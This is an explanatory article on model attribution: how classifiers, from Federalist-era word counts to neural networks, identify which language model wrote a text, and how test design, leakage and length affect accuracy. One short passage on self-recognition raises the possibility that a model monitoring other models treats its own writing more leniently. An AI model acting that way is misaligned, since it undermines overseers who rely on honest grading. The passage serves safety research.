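# How classifiers identify which language model wrote a text, and what they show about models' self-recognition

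## What it means to identify the model behind a text

Model attribution is the task of deciding which language model produced a text. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that generate text piece by piece. Attribution matters to investigators who want to trace a harmful text to the company behind the model, and to developers who suspect a rival of training a new model on their models' outputs.

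Identifying the model behind a text means working out, from the text alone, which of several models wrote it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave a program this task, using thousands of answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. The five models answered the same requests, and the program had to match each unlabeled answer to its model. Two of the paper's samples are ingredient lists built on orange-flavored Jello. ChatGPT's list has "2 (3 oz) packages" of it and one cup of tonic water, with a remark in brackets, while Claude's has "2 boxes" and tonic water with no amount. Neither list contains a company's name. The program picked the right model for 97.1% of answers it had not seen before, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the researchers tried the task themselves with only two models to choose from, they got 60% to 70%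 right, compared with 50% for random guessing, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*.

*A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (2024) defines attribution as a function that takes a text X and returns one of the labels 0, 1, …, k−1, where each label stands for one of k known generators. These k models are the candidate set, and the model that produced the text is the source model. A test is "closed" when the source model is always in the candidate set. The function always returns one of its k labels, so it attributes even a text by a person or an unlisted model to one of the candidates.

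*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the task more coarsely, as naming the model family, meaning all the versions and sizes that one developer releases under one name. Its GPT family includes GPT-3 through GPT-6 and future versions. "GPT" is therefore a complete answer for a text from GPT-6, though it may not be under the survey's definition if the candidate set lists GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 separately.

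Model attribution is closely related to three other techniques. Detection of AI-generated text determines only whether a human or a machine wrote something. Watermarking adds a statistical pattern to text as the model generates it, so it helps only where the provider has chosen to use it. Someone with access to a running system can also identify its model by sending it chosen questions, whereas attribution relies on text that already exists.

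### Terms

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The prompt is the text that a user supplies, such as a question, a newspaper headline or the first lines of a web page. Because the prompt largely fixes the topic, researchers usually give every candidate model the same prompts. Otherwise a program could score well by learning that one model happened to write about cooking and another about politics.

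A base model has learned only to continue text, so if it is given the start of a web page, it continues the page. A post-trained model is a base model that has been trained further to answer as an assistant. The familiar chat products all use post-trained models. Many developers release both kinds. Sun and colleagues, for instance, tested the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and its post-trained "instruct" version.

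The program that attributes a text to a model is called a classifier. During training, it receives correctly labeled texts and adjusts its internal numbers so that its output matches the labels as often as possible. A flexible enough classifier can score well on those texts by memorizing them, so researchers keep other texts back for testing. Sun and colleagues collected 11,000 responses from each model, trained on 10,000 and tested on the other 1,000.

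Accuracy is the share of test texts that receive the right label. It means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing and equals 1/K when K candidates appear equally often. An accuracy of 60% is a weak result with two candidates, but it is twelve times the chance level with twenty.

### From the Federalist Papers to chat models

*Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces the attribution of human writing back to work by Mendenhall in 1887. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) explains that such attribution assumes that each person has distinctive habits of language, and that those habits recur steadily enough from text to text to permit a comparison. Model attribution makes the same two assumptions about language models.

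The classic case is the *Federalist* papers, 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published anonymously in 1787 and 1788. Hamilton and Madison left conflicting claims to twelve of them. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) tried to determine who wrote the twelve by counting words. Sentence length couldn't separate the two men, since Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59. Words with a strong meaning were unreliable because their rates depend on the topic. "War", for example, is more common in an essay about armies than in one about voting. Mosteller and Wallace therefore relied on function words, the articles, prepositions and conjunctions that every topic needs. The best of them was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

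In one of their analyses Mosteller and Wallace combined many such words into a single score,

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where xᵢ is the rate of the i-th word in an essay and wᵢ is its weight. They chose the weights so that Hamilton's essays would score high and Madison's low. They used 48 papers of known authorship to pick the words and set the weights, and then tried the formula on another 48, which they called the calibrating set. Their reason was that words which look best in the material used to choose them tend to do worse elsewhere. It is the same reason researchers hold back test data today, and Mosteller and Wallace complained that studies of this type rarely took the precaution.

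They concluded that Madison wrote all twelve. Most historians agree, but a later conference paper, *The Twelve Disputed 'Federalist' Papers*, argues that many of the twelve, and perhaps all, were joint work. A method that must choose between Hamilton and Madison cannot return "both". Similarly, a closed test that must choose one language model from a list cannot report that two of them wrote a text together.

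By 2017 researchers were already using neural networks, the type of program behind modern language models, to attribute human writing, and some had begun to study the text these networks generate. In *Assessing the Stylistic Properties of Neurally Generated Text in Authorship Attribution*, Manjavacas, De Gussem and colleagues (2017) generated artificial Latin from the *Patrologia Latina*, a collection of church writings. They were still interested in human authors, and one of their aims was to find out whether generated text could supplement the samples of those who left little writing.

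In July 2020, *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues) showed that classifiers could tell apart variants of a single model, a news generator named Grover. Grover's three sizes were hard to distinguish, with a best accuracy of 43.7% against a chance level of 33.3%. Sampling settings, which control how far the model may stray from its most likely next token, were easier to identify. The best classifier picked the correct value of one setting from five options 59.7% of the time, against 20% by chance. Classifiers that ignored word order did almost as well as those that used it.

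In November 2020, Uchendu, Le and colleagues' *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation* tested whether classifiers could tell which of several separately built models had written a text, a task close to today's. They gave headlines of political news to eight generators and added the journalists' own articles as a ninth class. Many of the generators were easy to identify. Given a headline about Putin and Xi using the coronavirus crisis to extend their control, the first GPT model continued with a tearful domestic dialogue. XLM, a Facebook model, produced articles that averaged 441 words in four sentences. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It used measurements such as readability and the share of words that were articles or pronouns, and reached an average F1 score of 0.90. (F1 combines the share of a model's texts that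 the classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that model that are correct; 1 is perfect.) The classifier scored 1 for XLM, 0.79 for GPT-2 and 0.81 for the human journalists.

A year later the same group expanded the test into a public benchmark, *TURINGBENCH* (Uchendu, Ma and colleagues, 2021). They had 19 generators write articles from 10,000 news headlines. With the human originals, this made 20 classes and a chance level of 5%. They kept all articles from the same headline in the same portion of the data, so that no classifier was tested on a story it had seen in training. The best method, a neural network called RoBERTa with extra training on the task, reached an accuracy of about 82%, while a random forest using word frequencies reached 61%. Crowd workers had the easier task of deciding whether a human or a machine had written an article, and did little better than guessing.

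Uchendu and colleagues expected attribution to get harder as generators came to write more like people. Their F1 score fell from 0.90 to about 0.81 on a new candidate set, but this is weak support, because that set contained five versions of GPT-2 and three sizes of Grover, and closely related models are hard to separate however well they write. The results of 2025 point the other way. The chat models that Sun and colleagues tested write fluently and stay on the subject, without the gross defects of 2020, yet the classifier was right more often than any on TuringBench. The two scores are not strictly comparable, since five models from five companies are easier to tell apart than twenty classes, many of them closely related. Still, models clearly remained distinguishable as their prose improved.

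The early results therefore show how the method developed, but their numbers are a poor guide to current systems. Researchers have since moved to harder conditions. Shetty and colleagues use whole machine-written books, averaging about 49,000 words, and include books by models absent from the classifier's training data. Ko and colleagues train on text from older versions of a model family and test on text from newer ones.

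### Self-recognition and the outside classifier

Researchers can also ask a language model who wrote a text. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell that a text is its own output. It matters for AI safety because developers use models to grade and monitor other models' work, and a monitor that recognizes its own writing might treat it more leniently.

Suppose a model does no better than chance at picking out its own answers from a mixture of its own and other models' answers. Its score alone can't distinguish between two explanations. The answers may contain nothing that separates one model from another, in which case nobody could have succeeded and the failure shows nothing about this model in particular. Or the answers may differ in ways the model doesn't use.

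When a model misattributes a text, either the text lacked evidence of its author or the model failed to use it. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by training a separate classifier on other texts by the same models, then running it on the texts that the model misattributed. If the classifier identifies their authors, the texts contained the evidence.

A classifier's failure does not prove that a text lacks an authorship signal. The signal is the information a text contains about its source model, whether or not a given method finds it, so a classifier's accuracy shows only the minimum amount present. In the 2020 experiment, Uchendu and colleagues ran thirteen classifiers on the same collection of articles, and the classifiers' average F1 scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.90. Anyone who had tried only the worst classifier would have badly underestimated how much signal the articles contained.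 So when the classifier and the model both fail, the signal may be absent, or both may have missed it.

If a classifier recognizes a model's text better than the model itself does, the gap alone doesn't show why. The classifier has been trained on labeled examples, often thousands from each candidate, while a model that is simply asked has been given none. The model may never have had the chance to learn how its writing differs from that of other models.

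## Designing the test and knowing what its accuracy measures

An accuracy figure measures how well a classifier does on a particular set of models, prompts, text lengths and settings. Changing any of these can change the score, even if the models write exactly as before. This section uses two tests as examples. Sun and colleagues tested a classifier on five chat models, and it reached 97.1% accuracy. Ko and colleagues built MAABench, an October 2026 benchmark for identifying which model family produced a text.

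| | Five-chat-model test | MAABench |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek | GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, four versions each |
| Prompts | Dialogue requests and instructions | Headlines, titles and similar details from six types of writing |
| Training texts per candidate | 10,000 | 29,952 |
| Test texts per candidate | 1,000 | 1,997, plus further sets with new versions and new types of writing |
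| Length | First 512 tokens | 90 to 220 words |
| Sampling | Each provider's default | Temperature 0.7 for all |

### Candidates and prompts

The difficulty of a test depends heavily on which models it compares. Sun and colleagues ran their classifier on every pair of chat models, and its accuracy ranged from 97.2% for ChatGPT against DeepSeek to 99.9% for Gemini against DeepSeek. Accuracy varied more among four base models, from 81.7% for Llama against Qwen to above 95% for every other pair. A researcher who reported only one pair could therefore give a misleading impression of how well the classifier works. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, avoided this problem by using a fixed rule to choose models from eight families. They took the newest release in each family, or the largest general-purpose model where a release included several.

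The label also needs a definition. On MAABench, each label is a model family, but the training texts for each family come from only the oldest of its four versions. The "Claude" training texts all come from Claude Opus 4.6, and the "Gemini" texts from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Opus models are large and Flash models are small and fast, so some of the difference between the two labels may come from size rather than developer.

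When a model runs on a company's servers, researchers can't inspect what produced the text and know only the name of the service they queried. For example, Sun and colleagues call their xAI model Grok-2, but the service was named Grok-Beta. Modarres and colleagues point out that text from such services may carry traces of the provider's software as well as of the model. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *READER*, accept this and define each named version of a service as one candidate.

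All of these researchers gave every candidate the same prompts, but they asked for different kinds of text. Sun and colleagues gave assistant models requests from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues and instructions, and gave base models passages from web pages. The classifier scored 96.3% on four assistant models and 87.3% on their base versions. Because the prompts also differed, the gap can't be attributed to post-training alone.

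Ko and colleagues extracted a few details from each of a set of human texts, such as the headline of a news article or the name, category and star rating of a reviewed product. The models wrote from these details without seeing the original text. The researchers told them to leave out headings, lists and opening remarks, and to invent any names and figures they needed. This makes the test harder in a useful way, because a classifier can't identify a model by its frequent use of bullet points. The training data contains news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews, while patent abstracts and forum questions appear only in tests.

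### Equal numbers, lengths and settings

If 90% of the texts in a test came from ChatGPT, a program that always answered "ChatGPT" would score 90%. Using equal numbers of texts from each source removes this shortcut and sets chance accuracy at 1/K, where K is the number of possible sources. MAABench keeps the numbers equal for every prompt. Each model gets up to three attempts at an acceptable text, and if any family fails, Ko and colleagues drop the prompt for all five. This removed only 48 of 30,000 training prompts, too few to change the mix of topics much. Dropping only the failed texts would have left the families with slightly different prompts and different numbers of texts.

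Length is harder to equalize. *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) compared students' coursework with AI imitations of it. The students' written reflections averaged 440 characters, while the AI versions averaged between 1,578 and 2,329, so a program could probably sort most of them by counting characters.

MAABench's word limit reduces such gaps in length but doesn't eliminate them. The median Mistral text has 161 words, while 95% of Claude's texts have at least 180. A classifier that used only word count, assigning texts of up to 161 words to Mistral and longer ones to Claude, would get at least half of Mistral's texts and at least 95% of Claude's right. Its accuracy on this pair would be more than 72%, compared with 50% by chance.

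The 72% is a valid result, since answer length is a habit of a model. But it is a poor guide to anything else, because a user can remove that habit by asking for 100 words. When Sun and colleagues asked the four assistant models for 100-word answers, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%, so length had contributed little. Their 512-token cutoff alone would not have been enough to establish this, because an 80-token answer would still be noticeably shorter than a 512-token one.

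*Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) uses a stricter remedy, trimming the longer text in each pair of human and machine texts to the token count of the shorter. Applied to five models, this method would cut all five answers to the length of the shortest. That would remove the length cue completely, but it would also cut off the endings of most answers, and one terse model would limit how much text the classifier gets from the others.

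Finally, the sampling settings need to be the same for every model. Greedy decoding, the simplest setting, always takes the most likely next token. Random sampling sometimes takes other tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how often, with higher values making it more frequent. Ko and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for every model, and Modarres and colleagues used 1.0. Sun and colleagues left the chat models at their providers' defaults. Those defaults may differ, so the classifier could in principle have learned to tell apart the settings instead of the models.

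When one Llama model answered under four sampling methods, a classifier scored between 50.0% and 59.6% at telling pairs of methods apart, where chance is 50%. It scored 37.9% at identifying which of five temperatures was used, where chance is 20%. Sampling settings therefore have a real effect, but it is far too weak to account for much of a 97.1% score.

### Keeping training and test texts apart

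Answers to the same prompt resemble each other, most of all when the same model wrote them. Sun and colleagues measured this with ROUGE-1, a score for shared words that runs from 0 to 1. Pairs of answers from different chat models averaged 0.50, compared with 0.66 for pairs from the same model.

Suppose each model answers every prompt ten times, and a researcher randomly splits the answers between training and test sets. For nearly every test answer, the training set will contain several answers by the same model to the same prompt. A classifier can score well by finding the closest match and copying its label, but its accuracy will fall sharply on answers to new prompts.

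If each model answers each prompt only once, a random split can instead make the score too low. The training data may include other models' answers to a test prompt, but it can't include the true author's because that model's only answer is the one being tested. A classifier that matches texts by topic will then choose the wrong model.

Splitting the data by prompt prevents both problems, because all answers to a prompt go into either the training set or the test set. Ko et al. do this on MAABench. Modarres et al. and Liu et al. combine it with five-fold cross-validation. They divide the prompts into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. Liu et al. had 100 models answer each of 500 prompts, so in each round the classifier trains on 40,000 answers and is tested on 10,000 answers to 100 new prompts.

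Anything derived from a text needs the same care. *CHiPS* (2026), which studies human authors of Romanian texts, assigns each source text to training or testing before cutting it into fragments, because two pieces of one story share names and subject matter. Modarres and colleagues keep paraphrases in the same part as their originals. They also build their word lists and scale their measurements using only the training parts, a precaution Mosteller and Wallace also took.

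The effect of a leaky split on accuracy varies widely. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) measured it in a different text task, sorting purchase records into categories. For classifiers that learned from the words in the records, leakage raised accuracy in all 24 comparisons, by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points. In one dataset, a neural network correctly classified 54.0% of test records whose text had also appeared in training and 29.6% of new ones.

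Leakage can also produce a high score when there is little real difference to detect. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained a classifier on models' internal activations instead of their text. As a control, it tested the classifier on two models whose training differed only by a random division of the data. The classifier should have found little difference, but its score was nearly perfect. Identical copies of some data points were in both its training and test sets, and it was matching them. Keeping all copies of a data point in the same set removed this leak.

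An attribution researcher can run a similar control by taking one model's output and randomly dividing its prompts between two invented "models". The classifier has no real difference to learn, so an accuracy well above 50% would reveal a leak.

Sun and colleagues don't report whether they split by prompt, but another of their experiments makes it unlikely that shared prompts produced the high scores. They trained a classifier on four models' answers to UltraChat prompts, and it scored between 89.9% and 98.9% on answers to prompts from three other collections.

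### How accuracy grows with training data

With 10 training samples, Sun and colleagues' classifier was 40.3% accurate on the four assistant models. They compare this with a chance level of 20%, but chance is 25% with four candidates. Accuracy rose with more data and leveled off at 96.3% with about 10,000 samples.

Ko and colleagues applied the same method to MAABench with training sets of different sizes. On new texts of familiar types from familiar versions, it scored:

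| Training texts per family | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.4% | 4.6% |
| 3,000 | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| about 30,000 | 99.5% | 0.5% |

The gains look small as accuracy, but thirty times the data cut the errors to about a tenth.

A low score after training on little data may reflect the method more than the texts. On this test, which used the same test texts throughout, a method called OTBDetector scored 48.6% when trained on 1,000 texts per family and 99.4% when trained on all the data. Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, scored 98.7% with 1,000 training texts per family.

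### The best possible accuracy

How often two models write the same thing limits how accurately any method can tell them apart. For example, model A might begin 60% of its answers with "Certainly", 30% with "Sure" and 10% with "Here", while model B begins 10% with "Certainly", 30% with "Sure" and 60% with "Here". Someone who knew these figures and saw only the first word would attribute "Certainly" to A and "Here" to B, and would have to guess on "Sure". If A and B wrote equally many texts, this person would be right 75% of the time, and no method could do better from the first word alone.

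The same reasoning works for whole texts. Write Pₖ(x) for the probability that model k produces the text x under the conditions of the test. The best strategy is always to name the candidate with the largest Pₖ(x). With K equally frequent candidates, its accuracy is

A* = (1/K) Σₓ maxₖ Pₖ(x),

where the sum runs over all possible texts. In the example, the largest probabilities for the three words are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. They add up to 1.5, and half of that is 0.75.

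For two models the formula has a simpler form. The total variation distance between models P and Q is

TV = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

It is 0 if the two models produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text. The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half their difference. Applying this to every text gives

A* = ½ + ½ TV.

The imaginary models have a TV of 0.5, which again gives 75%.

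No one can calculate A* for real models by listing every possible text. But a classifier that has had no improper access to the test data can't beat A*, except by luck on a finite test. Its accuracy therefore sets a minimum for A*, and for two models it also sets a minimum for TV. Sun and colleagues' classifier separated ChatGPT from Claude with 99.3% accuracy, so

TV ≥ 2 × 0.993 − 1 = 0.986.

With 1,000 test texts from each model, the accuracy has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the minimum total variation distance (TV) could be closer to 0.98. For the base versions of Llama and Qwen, an accuracy of 81.7% implies a TV of at least 0.63.

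These minimums can be far below the true distance. In the sampling experiment, the classifier, which had learned only from examples of finished text, told Llama's greedy answers from its randomly sampled ones only 59.6% of the time, which implies a TV of at least 0.19. Greedy decoding normally gives a single fixed answer to each prompt, so anyone with the model and the list of prompts could regenerate those answers and check for an exact match. A long answer sampled at random would almost never match, so the true distance must be close to 1.

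A classifier's score is thus only loosely a ceiling, since it shows only that this accuracy can be reached on those texts. A language model that scores higher when asked who wrote them may still be well short of A*.

The minimum also holds only for the conditions of the test. Pₖ(x) changes with the prompts, the length limit and the temperature, so "the distance between ChatGPT and Claude" has no single value. If test answers leak into the training data, the argument fails, because the classifier can then score above the A* that applies to new prompts.

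### From accuracy to information

Accuracies from tests with different numbers of candidate models are hard to compare. One solution is to convert them to bits. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of K equally likely models takes log₂ K bits, or 2.32 bits for five models.

An imperfect classifier leaves some uncertainty about the source. Fano's inequality limits how much. If the error rate is e, the information that the text carries about its source model is at least

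log₂ K − h(e) − e log₂(K − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The term h(e) covers the uncertainty about whether the classifier is right. The last term covers the cases in which it is wrong and the source could be any of the other K − 1 models.

At 97.1% accuracy among five models, e is 0.029, h(e) is 0.19 and the last term is 0.06. The texts therefore carry at least 2.07 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the model with certainty.

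From a single answer, Liu and colleagues' classifier picked the right model out of 100 only 50.4% of the time. Identifying one model in 100 takes 6.64 bits of information, and the same calculation shows that an answer carried at least 2.36 bits on average. That is slightly more than a perfect score on a five-model test could demonstrate, so 50% accuracy on a long list can be better evidence of a strong signal than 97% on a short one. The two tests used different models and prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that one set of texts reveals more about which model wrote it than the other.

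### How evidence adds up

Most words reveal very little about which model wrote them, but a classifier can still do well by combining the evidence from many words. For two candidates, P and Q, the evidence in a word is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that P would write the word at that point to the probability that Q would. A positive value favors P, and a negative one favors Q. The evidence in the whole text is the sum of these values.

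Suppose that the evidence averages 0.02 nats per word in favor of the true author. (A nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit, equal to about 1.44 bits.) This multiplies the odds by about 1.02 with each typical word, so a single word is nearly worthless. Suppose also that the words are independent and that their total follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. After n words the total then averages 0.02n. When each word's evidence is this small, the variance is about twice the mean, or 0.04n, and the standard deviation is 0.2√n. The average total is therefore 0.02n / 0.2√n = 0.1√n standard deviations above zero. The classifier errs when the total falls on the wrong side of zero, which happens with these probabilities:

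| Words | Distance from zero, in standard deviations | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 250 | 1.6 | 6% |

Because of the square root, doubling the distance takes four times as much text.

In real text, words depend on one another, so much of the text repeats evidence that the classifier already has. Once an answer has begun a numbered list with "1.", any model will probably continue with "2.", so the second number adds much less evidence than the first. A formal opening likewise makes formal vocabulary more likely throughout.

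Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, include a correction for this in a formula for detecting machine-written text. If each token's score has a correlation of 0.3 with the next, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, n tokens carry only about as much evidence as 0.54n independent ones. Applied to the example above, this makes 250 words worth about 135, and the error rises from 6% to about 12%. Their formula for the number of tokens that a detector needs is

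n = (1/ρ) × [(z₁σ₀ + z₂σ₁) / (μ₁ − μ₀)]².

Here ρ is the correction of 0.54, μ₀ and μ₁ are the average scores per token for human and machine text, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on how many errors of each type the user will accept. In the simulation, the averages were 0.25 standard deviations apart, and the detector needed 298 tokens to catch 80% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones. If the averages were half as far apart, it would need four times as many tokens.

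The correction still assumes that tokens early and late in a text are equally informative, and they aren't. Janga and Zhan tested this with a real detector that scores a passage by its average log-likelihood, or how predictable its tokens are to the small model GPT-2. Measurements on 200-token passages implied that the detector would need about 1,100 tokens for 80% detection with 5% false alarms, while measurements on 10-token passages implied about 6,000. In attribution, the opening can be far more informative than an average stretch of text. Sun and colleagues' classifier got around 50% of the chat models' answers right from the first token alone. In the 0.02-nat example, one word would give only 54% accuracy on a two-way choice. Such calculations explain why longer texts help, but they can't replace a test at the length of interest.

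Independence is a more reasonable assumption for separate answers than for neighboring words, since a model that receives each request afresh can't carry anything over from one answer to the next. Liu and colleagues use this assumption to combine answers. Their classifier assigns every candidate model a probability for each answer, and they choose the candidate with the highest average log probability. With 100 answers from the same unknown model, accuracy rose from 50.4% to 96.2%. The method also requires that the choice of prompts not depend on the model. If a company sent its programming questions to one model and its marketing copy to another, the answers would differ by topic, and a classifier trained on them could score well by learning which model received which requests.

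## Classifiers that count words, characters and grammar

The odds calculation in the previous section treats the evidence in each word as known, but in practice a classifier has to estimate it from labeled texts. The simplest classifier that works well counts words and short phrases, gives each one a weight and adds up the weights. Mosteller and Wallace scored the *Federalist* papers in a similar way, but with a few hand-picked words instead of thousands of phrases.

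### Turning a text into numbers

The program first splits each text into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive items. "Certainly! Here are two recipes" contains five single words and four pairs: "certainly here", "here are", "are two" and "two recipes". The counts don't record word order beyond the pair, and they usually leave out punctuation.

In raw counts, words like "the" swamp everything else. A weighting called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects this by multiplying each count by a factor that is larger for rarer n-grams:

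TF-IDF(t, d) = tf(t, d) × ln(N / df(t)).

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times the n-gram t occurs in the text d, N is the number of training texts, and df(t) is the number of training texts that contain t. If 500 of 10,000 training answers contain "certainly", each occurrence of the word has a weight of ln 20, or about 3.0. A word that occurs in all 10,000 answers has a weight of ln 1, which is zero, however often a text repeats it.

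That zero is a drawback for attribution, because models differ in how often they use even the most common words. Scikit-learn, a popular programming library, avoids it by using ln((1 + N)/(1 + df(t))) + 1 as its default factor, so a word found in every text still has a factor of 1. The library also rescales each text's values so that they don't grow with the text's length. Some researchers, including Modarres and colleagues, also replace tf with 1 + ln tf. Ten occurrences of a word then count as 3.3, which limits the influence of one repetitive answer.

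### From numbers to a verdict

Logistic regression turns these numbers into a probability. To choose between models A and B, it multiplies each n-gram's value by a weight and adds the results to get a score s. The probability that A wrote the text is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The following weights are invented, and for simplicity each phrase has the value 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't:

| Phrase | Weight |
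|---|---|
| "certainly" | +2.0 |
| "overall" | +0.8 |
| "according to" | −1.5 |

A text with "certainly" and "overall" scores 2.8, which gives model A a 94% probability. If the text also contains "according to", the score falls to 1.3 and the probability to 79%. A text with none of the three phrases scores zero, so the classifier gives each model a 50% probability.

With more than two candidates, the classifier has separate weights for each model k and uses them to compute a score sₖ. The probability that model k wrote the text is e^(sₖ) divided by the sum of e^(sⱼ) over all candidates j.

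Training finds the weights that make the correct labels as probable as possible. It sets all the weights together, so if "certainly" and "overall" nearly always occur in the same answers, it can split the evidence between them instead of counting it twice. Modarres and colleagues had up to 10,000 word and character features but only about 5,100 training answers in each round, so the classifier could have overfitted, finding weights that matched chance patterns in those answers. The usual protection is a penalty on large weights. They chose its strength by testing four settings on prompts held back from the training data.

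Researchers can read a trained classifier's weights directly. Sun and colleagues ranked them to find the ten phrases most typical of each chat model, many of which were transitions or words of emphasis. Some of the phrases need interpretation. One of the top phrases for Llama was "explanation the", which appeared because the program had dropped the line break in answers where the heading "Explanation" was followed by a sentence starting with "The".

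This classifier, using single words and word pairs, identified the source of 85.5% of answers from the five chat models and 83.7% from the four smaller assistant models. The neural classifier's 97.1% was for text that included punctuation and formatting. When Sun and colleagues removed these for a fairer comparison, it scored 95.1% on the chat models and 93.8% on the smaller ones. The word counts therefore captured most of the difference between the models, but they led to nearly three times as many errors on the chat models as the neural classifier made.

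Word order explains only part of that gap. The neural classifier still scored 88.9% on both groups when trained and tested on answers whose words had been shuffled. The words alone therefore contained more evidence than logistic regression had used.

### Grammar, vocabulary and characters

Word choice depends on the topic as well as the author, so researchers also count features that depend less on the topic. Measuring writing style with such counts is called stylometry.

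Function words are the oldest of these features. Modarres and colleagues measure the share of function words in a text and, separately, the shares of pronouns, modal verbs such as "might", and connectives.

Part-of-speech n-grams replace each word with its grammatical class, so "the old house" and "a new theory" both become determiner, adjective, noun. The classifier then counts runs of these labels. *StylOch at PAN*, a 2025 paper on stylometric classification, counts runs of one to four labels and includes punctuation and stray spaces, since a doubled space can come from a human slip or from the software that processed the text. The paper contrasts this open-ended counting with StyloMetrix, a fixed list of 195 features such as tenses, types of pronoun and modal verbs. The fixed list is easier to interpret, but it can't detect habits its designers didn't think of.

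The usual measure of vocabulary diversity is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so it partly measures length. Modarres and colleagues therefore also calculate it within a sliding window of 10 or 50 words and average the results.

Character n-grams are runs of letters, spaces and punctuation marks. They capture word endings, short function words, capital letters and list markers without a grammar program. Counts of single letters are of little use because the five chat models use each letter about equally often.

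Logistic regression works well with phrase counts, but it can't easily use a measurement whose middle values distinguish one model from another. If model A writes sentences of medium length and model B writes very short and very long ones, no single weight on sentence length will separate them. Decision trees can separate them because they split the texts at thresholds. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by earlier trees.

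Modarres and colleagues' results on eight models, with a chance level of 12.5%, show where this flexibility matters. They compared logistic regression with a small neural network, which can also learn such patterns, on the same features:

| Features | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Length, layout, punctuation and repetition | 52.4% | 59.9% |
| Vocabulary statistics and part-of-speech n-grams | 60.7% | 66.8% |
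| Word and character n-grams | 80.1% | 79.7% |

The more flexible method scored six to eight points higher with the style measurements but no higher with the n-grams. Adding all the other features and a neural network's representation of the text to the n-grams raised logistic regression's score only to 81.4%.

### The fingerprint study

McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues argued in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (May 2024; published by a workshop in January 2025) that simple counts could compete with neural classifiers. They counted runs of characters, words and part-of-speech labels in five public collections of human and machine writing, kept up to 2,000 features of each type, and trained gradient-boosted trees on them.

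Most of their experiments concerned detection, but two also required the classifier to name the model. Its average F1 score was 0.94 when choosing among a human, ChatGPT and Google's Flan-T5, and 0.91 when choosing among a human, ChatGPT and Claude. These are good scores, but each test included only two models, from different companies.

The researchers also compared how well the classifier detected text from a model called GPT-J using different types of feature. Character n-grams alone reached an F1 score of 0.96, part-of-speech n-grams 0.88 and word n-grams 0.77, while all three together reached 0.95. McGovern and colleagues suggest that word n-grams did worst because they depend so much on topic. A second test supports this, as word n-grams reached 0.86 when the texts were all student essays, a narrower range of writing. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to words, because the word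 n-grams included only runs of two or more words. The classifier therefore never counted a single word such as "upon", the best clue in the *Federalist* papers.

Their most informative experiment tested whether the classifier had learned a model's style or only its subjects. They trained it to detect one model's writing, then changed either the type of text or the model. The share of machine texts it caught fell by only 0.01 on average for a new type of text from the same model family, but by 0.62 for the same type of text from a different family. The classifier had therefore learned something specific to the family from the counts.

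These classifiers still depend somewhat on subject matter. In a collection of questions and answers, leaving one subject area out of the training data lowered the average F1 score on that area from 0.985 to 0.818.

### Results on more and newer models

Later studies have tested counting on larger sets of candidates. *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples* (Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues, 2025) combined StyloMetrix features with n-grams to sort texts into seven classes. It reached a Matthews correlation of up to 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mikros describes a study that extended the approach to Japanese, using function words, pairs of part-of-speech labels and phrase patterns on texts from seven models. The texts clustered by model, with those from Llama 3.1 especially distinctive.

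Counting did much worse in Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues' *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025), where classifiers had to attribute texts to one of twelve models or to a human. Boosted trees using word counts were right 53.6% of the time, compared with 71.0% for BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. Some of the models were closely related, such as two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Mixtral. Word counts fell behind in telling models apart, but they gave the best result of any method on the human texts, with an F1 score of 0.99 against BERT's 0.91.

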